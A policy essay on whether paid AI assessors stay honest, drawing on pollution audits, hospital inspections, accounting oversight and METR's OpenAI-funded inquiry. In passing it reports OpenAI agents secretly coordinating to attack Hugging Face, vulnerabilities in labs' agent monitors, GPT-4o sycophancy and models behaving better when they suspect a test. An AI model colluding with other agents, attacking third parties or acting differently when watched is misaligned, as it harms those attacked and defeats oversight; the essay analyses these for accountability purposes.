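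Even a perfect proof shows only which software and weights produced an answer. It covers the system prompt, classifiers and tools only if the designers include them in what the chip measures or the proof describes. It provides no evidence about how the model behaves in a long conversation or whether the certified model was safe to begin with. If ChatGPT had used hardware attestation in April 2025, it would have confirmed that users were getting the GPT-4o update OpenAI had approved, which the company soon rolled back for sycophancy.

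## Whether assessors stay honest when the assessed company pays

A chip can prove which model an assessor tested, but not that the assessor tried hard to break the model or reported the result honestly. In most assessment markets, the company chooses the assessor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An assessor may therefore lose the client by refusing a certificate, but it usually keeps the client if it gives a false pass, which readers rarely discover.

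Suppose an assessor earns a profit of $100,000 a year from one developer and expects five more years of work. If refusing a certificate makes the developer 60 percentage points more likely to leave, refusal costs the assessor $300,000 on average. If outsiders have a 2% chance of tracing a false pass back to the assessor, the penalty must exceed $15 million for refusal to be more profitable. These figures are invented, but they show how even a large penalty can fail to deter false passes when exposure is unlikely.

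Dishonest assessments of behavioral stability claims probably have a small chance of being exposed. If attackers break a certified model, the assessor can reply that the attack was new or that the developer had changed the system since the test. An assessor can also be lenient while reporting only accurate numbers, for example by using a fixed list of attacks instead of adaptive ones, or by stopping after 15 attempts instead of 200.

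In other industries, a false pass may come to light only after a disaster. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified as meeting a respected labor standard in 2012. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked emergency exits.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that changing assessors' incentives makes them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors of industrial plants were chosen and paid.

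Since 1996, Gujarat had required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict because a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

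Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In 2009 and 2010, the new system worked like this:

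1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability of a recheck, but nobody announced the visits.
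4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. The auditors there had not known their work might be checked, so the comparison shows how they normally reported.

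Under the old system, auditors had been making up results. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) from boilers, but 59% of the recheck readings were above it. They also reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, which let a plant pass without looking unusually clean.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
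| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limits in auditors' reports, compared with rechecks, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the rechecks found.

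About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

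The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on auditors. Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the high readings were real, including those plants' records of earlier violations.

### What the experiment can't separate

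Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and rechecks as a single package. They had too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, they could still win clients by being lenient, even if their work was rechecked. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip measurements.

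The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system. The pollution auditors reported under that system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus itself helped, though the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors could earn it, and something else could have changed at the same time.

Tentative evidence also supports rechecks. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after one of their clients had a recheck, even though the result didn't affect the auditors' pay and the researchers didn't send it to the regulator. The auditors may have realized that somebody could be checking their work.

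An AI scheme that copied only the central fund could not be expected to produce the 80% improvement. Pollution is also easier to measure than resistance to manipulation, because the Gujarat auditors and the people who rechecked their work used the same standard procedures.

### Emissions tests and factory audits

In New York State's vehicle emissions testing, customers can easily switch assessors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 private facilities, most of them repair shops. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency.

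Competition had a larger effect on tests that were easier to manipulate. For cars built before 1996, a mechanic could temporarily alter the car to pass the tailpipe test, or even test a different car. Newer cars had a computerized system that was harder to fool. Tests of a language model are probably more like the tailpipe test, because the assessor has so much freedom to choose the attacks.

The study also suggests that fee rules alone accomplish little. Bennett and colleagues describe a market with restricted prices where a facility could still profit from leniency, because a satisfied driver might return for repairs and servicing worth thousands of dollars a year. California's SB 813 forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but a verifier could still hope that a satisfied developer will hire it again. The temptation to be lenient is greater for a firm such as Schellman, which sells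 several other services.

Factory audits provide more direct evidence of how findings vary with who pays. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods paid. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and more when the team had better training.

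Both studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned the competitors or the payers. Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates, although they found that differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain the pattern. Short and colleagues counted the violations auditors recorded, which may differ from those that existed. But they compared audits of the same factory over time, and the brands usually decided who paid, so it is unlikely that good factories chose to pay for their own audits.

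### When reputation and liability restrain assessors

The same research found some evidence that assessors with more to lose behave better. In New York, established facilities were less lenient in response to competition than new ones, and facilities with loyal customers were less likely to become lenient when competitors appeared. An AI auditor with a secure income and a good reputation might similarly refuse a certificate that a struggling startup would grant.

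Research on making lead auditors sign their reports indicates that personal responsibility can help too. The factory study's finding about training suggests that skill and professional standards can counteract some of the commercial pressure.

Gujarat's auditors risked losing their certification, which would have ended their business, but they made up readings anyway. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, so auditors had little reason to fear getting caught. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Reputation and liability seem to keep assessors honest only if someone checks their work. AI buyers usually can't tell a careful test from a weak one, so reputation and liability are unlikely to be enough without rechecks.

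### An inquiry that ran on OpenAI's credits

METR avoids the usual conflict by accepting no money from AI companies, including those it assesses. It is funded mainly by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but in an earlier fundraising post, METR's Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

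However, METR accepts free use of the companies' models, sometimes in large amounts. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking benchmark found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

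METR took no payment for this work but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so the investigators used the credits to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. As Stan (2026) notes in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the model they used for this was from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack.

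OpenAI probably had more influence over METR through access than through money. METR's *Updates* announced in August that the organization had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so $400,000 was less than 1% of what it had just raised. METR could have paid for the credits, but only OpenAI could provide the transcripts or let METR into its offices.

OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It agreed to seven questions and a fixed period, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. It could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from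 OpenAI.

To help readers judge the result, METR published the terms of the agreement, marked the reasoning it had paraphrased, and stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. In a footnote, METR adds that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

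This unusually candid admission shows that a conflict of interest remains even when the assessed company pays no fee. METR wants developers to give it access again, much as an auditor in Gujarat wanted the plant to hire it again.

Readers made the same complaint on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents and its free credits depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. That commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its original two days proved too short. The investigators still couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

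METR's dependence on developers hasn't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. In 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. This is good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever it sees, but outsiders can't tell which findings it would have worded more bluntly if its access had been secure.

### Which link each remedy cuts

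In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a system with several features that worked in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. The proposal leaves the testing to private auditors partly because, in the Federation's view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral experts.

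The weak point is voluntary membership. A developer couldn't replace a strict auditor, but it might be able to leave the scheme, and a clearinghouse that relied on its fees would have a reason to keep it happy. Compulsory membership would remove that threat. The clearinghouse should also recheck some of the auditors' work, because random assignment alone doesn't reveal a false pass.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves in place |
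|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | Payment for a favorable report | The hope of repeat business or other contracts |
| Pooled funding | Direct payment by the assessed company | The company's choice of assessor, unless someone else makes it |
| Random assignment | Hiring a lenient assessor or replacing a strict one | Bribes, and the company's control over access |
| Mandatory rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The company's choice of the next assessor |
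| Rechecks | False passes that nobody notices | The motive to be lenient, if nothing happens to those caught |
| Legal right of access | Shutting out an assessor that criticizes the company | The company's choice of assessor and control of the fee |

Rotating auditors has a mixed record. The factory study suggests that familiarity makes auditors record fewer violations, but Gujarat's three-year limit failed to keep auditors honest because each plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which reformed American auditing, didn't include it.

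A legal right of access matters more in AI than in pollution control because the company holds so much of the evidence. The Illinois audit law includes such a right, which makes it harder for a developer to pressure an auditor by withholding access, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An inquiry like METR's would also need computing resources, which a law could require developers to supply.

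### If only a few assessors are competent

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use. By contrast, few organizations can assess a frontier model well. Barnes says METR competes directly with AI companies for researchers, and those companies' pay has been rising rapidly.

One advantage of a small pool of assessors is that a developer has fewer lenient competitors to turn to. In New York, facilities became more lenient as competitors multiplied. But there are also only a few frontier developers, so an assessor that lost one could lose a large part of its work. A small pool therefore makes it more important to keep developers from choosing their own assessors.

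Random assignment would still help with only two or three candidate assessors. Its main benefit is that the assessor doesn't owe the job to the developer, which holds even if conflicts of interest rule out all but one. But every assessor in the pool has to be competent, because a developer assigned a weak one could get a false pass by luck.

Pooled funding works with any number of assessors and could attract more if it pays well enough. Gujarat's central fund paid nearly twice the market price. An AI fund would have to pay for computing as well as salaries, or assessors would keep depending on free credits.

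Requiring developers to switch between assessment organizations would work badly. If only two organizations are competent, each would get the developer back after one turn, and both would repeatedly have to relearn a complicated company. Rotating individual assessors within an organization would be cheaper. It also fits the evidence better, since the factory study found that fewer violations were recorded when the same auditor returned, and all the auditors worked for one company.

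Rechecks are harder to arrange because they need a second competent assessor. If two private organizations regularly recheck each other, each has a reason to go easy on the other. A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute would be a better choice if it had time and the developer were required to give it access.

The recheck rate would also have to be higher than in Gujarat. If a recheck always exposes a false pass, a 20% rate gives an assessor that issues five false passes a 67% chance of being caught at least once. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants a year, so a dishonest one would soon issue five false passes. An assessor of frontier models might complete only five assessments a year. For a 90% chance of catching it within a year, the recheck rate would have to be 37% even if all five were false passes, and 90% if only one was.

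Checking AI assessments is easier in one respect, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of the tested system, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. A rechecker could first rerun a sample of the assessor's tests on that copy, which would expose invented results. They would then need to try their own attacks to see whether the assessor had chosen easy ones. Different results from these attacks wouldn't prove dishonesty, since two capable teams can find very different numbers of weaknesses. An accuracy bonus should therefore never penalize an assessor for finding more failures than the recheck did.

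The threat of decertification is also less believable when there are few assessors, because removing one of three would eliminate a third of the capacity. A pay cut penalizes an assessor without losing that capacity. In the second year of the Gujarat program, the least accurate auditors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate ones, but they could keep working and improve.

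## Whether accreditors catch bad assessors

Rechecks help only if somebody does them, and in most certification schemes that job would fall to the accreditor. An accreditor may neglect it because of accreditation capture, meaning it serves the assessors or industry it oversees instead of the people who rely on certificates. It may also lack the staff, legal powers or methods to find a bad assessor.

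A buyer can't easily tell whether an accreditor is incapable or captured, since a bad assessor keeps its accreditation either way. More staff and stronger powers would help an incapable accreditor, but a captured one might not use them. The clearest sign of capture is an accreditor that knows about bad work and does nothing, although weak legal powers can cause the same inaction.

Assessors can capture an accreditor that lives on their fees, because it loses income when it expels one. Competition between accreditors adds pressure, because a rejected assessor can apply to a more lenient one. Shared staff are also a risk, since people rarely want to embarrass their colleagues. CHEA (2026), an American association concerned with college accreditation, describes draft federal rules that would stop the agencies that accredit colleges from sharing personnel, offices or computer systems with related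 trade associations. Those agencies inspect colleges directly, so they do an assessor's job despite their name. The draft would also make it easier for new agencies to enter the market, which could lower costs but would give colleges more chances to find a lenient one.

Accreditors can also settle for reviewing paperwork. This is cheaper and causes less friction than repeating an assessor's tests, but it is unlikely to expose a false result in a neat report.

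### The PIP breast implants

In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe a fraud that an assessor missed for about a decade. Around 2000, managers at the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began randomly filling some breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. They kept the purchases of industrial silicone out of the company's books and falsified invoices to make it look as if PIP had bought the expected amount of medical gel.

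The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had hired. EU law required it to examine PIP's quality system and design documents and to check that PIP kept following that system. TÜV assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it each time. It announced every visit in advance, never physically inspected an implant, and never audited PIP's business records.

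A French public agency received information about possible problems in 2009, and a criminal investigation exposed the fraud the next year. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. Neither TÜV nor the authorities in Germany, which had designated it as a notified body, had uncovered the fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law had required of TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national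 law to decide when patients could claim damages.

This ruling makes PIP look more like a failure of the rules than a case of capture. An official who checked TÜV's visits against the directive could have concluded that TÜV had done everything the directive generally required. An accreditor that only checks whether an assessor followed the procedure can't make up for a procedure that leaves out the important test.

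National courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, while all the German decisions up to that point had ruled in TÜV's favor. A French appeals court sided with TÜV in 2015, but AP reported in 2018 that France's highest court had overturned that decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in a separate 2020 case that a notified body could in principle be liable for harm to patients.

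In February 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its authorized supplier and the number of implants it had made. A German appeals court had concluded that the fraud was too sophisticated for TÜV to be expected to find it. PIP's false invoices support the German view, but an assessor could have asked the supplier for its sales figures, which PIP would have found harder to falsify.

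A second ruling, in May 2021, meant about 2,700 women were due compensation (DW, *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants*, 2021). French case law has since become stricter. In two 2024 judgments, France's highest court held that a certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). These rulings give assessors a reason to be more careful, but they came more than a decade after the fraud ended.

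In 2013 the EU also introduced joint assessments of notified bodies, in which experts from the European Commission and other member states join a body's national authority in examining it. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 over the following years. The fall suggests the new scrutiny had an effect, but it doesn't show how many bodies were incompetent, because some probably merged or left for commercial reasons.

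The 2017 Medical Device Regulation made the assessments tougher. Notified bodies must now visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished products. The judges in Aix thought TÜV should have made this comparison. An assessor could do something similar for a language model by checking whether a host uses as much computing as the certified model would need to answer the same number of requests, since a host that had secretly switched to a smaller model would use less.

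### What repeat inspections of American hospitals found

Government inspectors have repeated some private inspections of American hospitals, which gives unusually direct evidence of what private assessors miss. Hospitals must meet federal safety conditions to treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Most show that they do by passing a private inspection. The organizations that carry out these inspections are called "accrediting organizations", but in the terms used here they are the assessors. The accreditor is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that approves these organizations.

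CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the latest published "disparity rates", which CMS calculates like this:

1. A private assessor inspects a hospital.
2. State inspectors carry out their own full inspection within 60 days, without knowing what the assessor found.
3. CMS compares the results. If the state found a serious deficiency and the assessor recorded nothing comparable, the whole inspection counts as a miss.
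4. The disparity rate is the number of misses divided by the number of repeat inspections, including those in which the state found nothing serious.

The rate for hospitals was 42% in fiscal year 2019 and 45% in fiscal year 2020, although that year's inspections stopped in March because of the pandemic. There were no inspections in 2021.

| Type of facility and year | Repeat inspections | State found serious deficiencies | Assessor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Misses as a share of facilities with serious deficiencies |
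|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Hospitals, 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |
| Outpatient surgery centers, 2019 | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

The last column is a better guide to the assessors' performance than the official disparity rate. An assessor that recorded no problems at any of the 99 hospitals would have had a rate of 48%, only slightly worse than the actual 42%. The rate for home health agencies was just 8%, mainly because they had far fewer serious problems for assessors to miss. A certifier of AI agents could look good for the same reason if most of its clients happened to sell safe products.

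The measure is also somewhat unfair to assessors because it gives no partial credit. In 2020, the Joint Commission, the largest hospital assessor, had a disparity rate of 100% for five psychiatric hospitals, even though at each one it had recorded some of the same problems as the state. A hospital can also change in 60 days, but that is a less convincing excuse for missing building defects, such as poor fire protection, which account for many of the misses.

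Assessors did much better on CMS's other measures. From 2017 to 2019, CMS scored them on, for example, whether their letters to hospitals contained the required information (92% to 97%) and whether they reported the right number of completed inspections (95% to 99%). CMS later acknowledged that these measures were administrative and didn't test how well assessors judged compliance.

CMS also lacked power over the Joint Commission until a 2008 law gave it the same authority it had over other assessors. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, had called for that change. But the disparity rate for hospitals was still 47% in 2018, so a lack of authority can't be the whole explanation.

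A better explanation is that the measurements had few consequences for the assessors. CMS's June 2026 rule, *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest*, notes that the agency had previously handled poor performance through conversations or letters, without a specific plan of correction. CMS could remove a hospital's approved status after a bad repeat inspection, but that penalized the hospital more than the assessor that had passed it.

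### Why CMS stopped repeating inspections

The 2026 rule, which takes effect in June 2027, addresses several ways that hospitals can capture the assessors who inspect them (CMS, 2026). Assessors had been selling these hospitals consulting, including practice inspections. The rule will ban assessors from conducting practice inspections before a hospital's first accreditation or within 12 months of a renewal. Assessors with unacceptable scores will have to submit correction plans, which CMS will make public. CMS also found that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them. Assessors will have to withdraw accreditation from any expelled facility.

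But the rule also ends the routine repeat inspections that showed how much assessors were missing. CMS had proposed to keep them and add a second method, in which government observers accompany the assessor. Most commenters wanted the repeat inspections phased out or dropped, and CMS agreed. State inspectors will still investigate complaints about accredited hospitals, but complaints aren't a representative sample.

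Under the new method, observers count how many of the Medicare conditions the assessor examines. An assessor that examines 75 of the 100 conditions it should has a "process disparity rate" of 25%. In an early pilot, the average across 11 hospital inspections was 10%. This average can't be compared with the old 42%, because the new rate measures whether assessors looked at a subject, while the old one measured whether they noticed the problem. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* confirms that the observers won't carry out a separate inspection.

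Observing an inspection can show why an assessor missed a problem, which a repeat inspection might not. In the pilot, observers saw inspectors accept a hospital's word without checking it, and use yes-or-no checklists where state inspectors would have investigated further. CMS also argues that observation is fairer, because both teams see the hospital on the same day, and less of a burden on hospitals.

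Inspectors who know the government is watching may work harder than usual, much as a language model may behave better when it suspects a test. CMS had worried that assessors would send their best teams to the pilot, but it saw few repeat inspectors and concluded that they hadn't. The lack of repeats doesn't show that the same inspectors are as careful when the government isn't watching.

CMS dropped an embarrassing measurement at the request of the people it oversees, which can look like regulatory capture. The evidence is mixed, because CMS also imposed new limits on the assessors' consulting business, which a captured agency would have had little reason to do. Dropping the measurement still leaves the public with less information about whether assessors find serious problems. CMS could have kept a small random sample of repeat inspections to check whether good scores under observation were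 reliable.

### Whether inspecting auditors makes them better

Research on company audits is more encouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit companies listed in the US. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. The board can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so it doesn't lose income when it expels an audit firm.

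Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors, so researchers could compare those auditors with ones the board could inspect. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) did this for foreign companies listed in the US. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups of auditors hadn't differed noticeably before the inspections began.

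DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that audit firms issued more negative opinions on clients' financial controls after inspectors identified more faults in the firms' audits of those controls. A nervous auditor may raise false alarms, but the increase came among clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that the extra criticism was deserved.

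Neither study randomly assigned the inspections, and countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways from those that allowed them. Both studies also rely on indirect signs of audit quality, because nobody repeated the audits. Still, they suggest that inspecting an assessor's files can improve its work if the inspector chooses the files and can punish the firm. This may work better for financial audits than for AI assessments, because an audit file can contain bank confirmations and contracts that an inspector can trace to other parties. An inspector reading a log of failed attacks on an AI can see what the tester tried, but needs to know about stronger attacks to see what the tester left out.

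### Who checks the assessors of AI

Many AI vendors hold SOC 2 reports, and the main quality check on the accountants who issue them is peer review. Every three years, an accounting firm hires another firm to examine a sample of its work, which must include SOC 2 reports if it issues them. The reviewer is therefore competent in the subject, but the firm under review chooses and pays it, and the two may be competitors or potential business partners. The reviewer reads the firm's files but doesn't retest its clients' systems. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has issued guidance to help peer reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work.

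A dispute in 2026 showed what peer reviews might have to catch. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and other certifications and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. The allegations remain unproven, but if they are true, an anonymous post exposed the false reports rather than a peer review.

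AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor because AIUC does that job itself, along with others such as selling insurance to the companies it certifies. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would lose money if the agents it insures failed.

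That differs from the rating agencies, but the incentive covers only losses AIUC has insured. If a certified agent has no AIUC policy, or if it harms people whose losses the policy excludes, AIUC may pay nothing. Insurance also doesn't reveal weaknesses that AIUC's own tests miss until someone exploits them. An outside laboratory could test a sample of the certified agents and publish how often it disagreed with AIUC.

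The EU has gone furthest in preventing accreditors from competing. Under Regulation 765/2008, each member state has a single accreditor, which may not sell consulting or compete with the assessors it oversees or with other national accreditors. Assessors normally have to use the accreditor in their own country, so a German laboratory that loses its accreditation usually can't buy a new one in France.

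This closes off some routes to capture, but not all. National accreditors still charge assessors fees, although a monopoly can afford to lose a client more easily than a company with rivals can. If the accreditor lacks people who understand adversarial testing, its monopoly also leaves assessors and buyers with no better alternative. Other European accreditors examine it in peer assessments, but they may lack this expertise too.

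Voluntary schemes often don't specify who may assess AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord released by the White House on September 29, 2026 asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators without defining their qualifications or independence. Desai runs Schellman, which would benefit if the rules excluded less established firms. But the objection is sound, because an accreditor can't remove a bad assessor from a scheme that admits anyone.

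### Features that help accreditors catch failures

Repeat testing was the best way to find out what assessors had missed. State inspectors learned far more about hospital assessors than CMS did by scoring letters and reports. It mattered that the inspectors had not seen the assessors' findings first. In the PIP case, nobody overseeing the assessor seems to have tested the implants independently until outsiders warned about them.

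But finding failures wasn't enough to reduce them. CMS published high disparity rates year after year, and assessors kept missing serious problems. In Gujarat, by contrast, rechecks affected auditors' pay, and false reports fell sharply. The PCAOB can punish firms too, and its inspections seem to have improved their work even without full repeat audits. An accreditor that depends on income from the assessors it might expel has a reason to keep its penalties mild.

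An AI accreditor could check an assessor by planting a flaw in an agent and having what looks like an ordinary customer hire the assessor to test it. Medical laboratories already analyze samples whose correct results the test organizers know.

Suppose the accreditor planted flaws in models ten times and required the assessor to find at least five of them. An assessor that finds 80% of such flaws would fail less than 1% of the time. One that finds only 12.5%, about the rate at which assessors caught the problems in the 48 deficient hospitals, would pass less than 1% of the time. The accreditor would have to make the flaws realistic and create new ones for each round, since assessors would soon learn to look for the old ones. But it would know which flaws were there, which it can't know when two teams attack an ordinary model and find different weaknesses.

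## Whether one country should accept another's certificates

An accreditor could plant flaws to check its own assessors, but many buyers rely on certificates from abroad. If a German assessor certifies an agent and an American hospital buys it, the hospital depends on an accreditor in Berlin that it has probably never heard of. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction or scheme accepts assessments made under another, so the vendor doesn't need a second assessment. But if a weak assessor in one member country passes an agent that should have failed, the other members accept that result too.

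People use "mutual recognition" for three arrangements that require different amounts of trust. Suppose a company in Chicago wants to sell a certified agent in Paris.

1. Governments accept each other's assessors. An American laboratory tests the agent against European rules, and the EU accepts the result. Neither side changes its rules.
2. Accreditors accept each other after peer review. The French accreditor treats a certificate from an assessor accredited in the US as equivalent to one from an assessor it accredited itself. This doesn't oblige the French government, or any buyer, to accept the certificate.
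3. Regulators accept each other's rules as equivalent. If companies can legally sell the agent in Chicago, they can sell it in Paris.

The third arrangement is rare. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 agreements on accepting assessments but found only two examples of this arrangement, one within the EU and the other between Australia and New Zealand. Even Australia and New Zealand exempt some goods, including road vehicles and certain foods. TACD, a forum of American and European consumer groups, points out in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that equivalence leaves two different procedures in place and treats them as the same because "in theory" they produce similar results.

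### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) was the first major agreement between the EU and the US to accept each other's product assessments. It covered six sectors, and business groups hoped it would save more than $1.5 billion by ending duplicate tests. Each side kept its own standards and regulations but accepted the other's assessors, provided their assessments gave the same assurance as domestic ones.

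| Sector | What happened | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 | The industry already relied on international standards |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In operation since December 2000 | Relatively simple requirements, and both sides named dozens of assessors |
| Recreational boats | In operation from 2000 to 2006 | The EU added noise and emissions rules that the agreement didn't cover |
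| Electrical safety | Never began | The American regulator insisted on inspecting European laboratories itself |
| Medical devices | Abandoned in 2003 | The regulators disagreed about risk and didn't finish the trial period |
| Drug manufacturing | Stalled until the two sides rewrote this part in 2017 | The American regulator wanted to examine each EU country separately |

By 2016, the parts in operation covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute much of the failure to differences between the two regulatory systems and to a lack of trust between the regulators.

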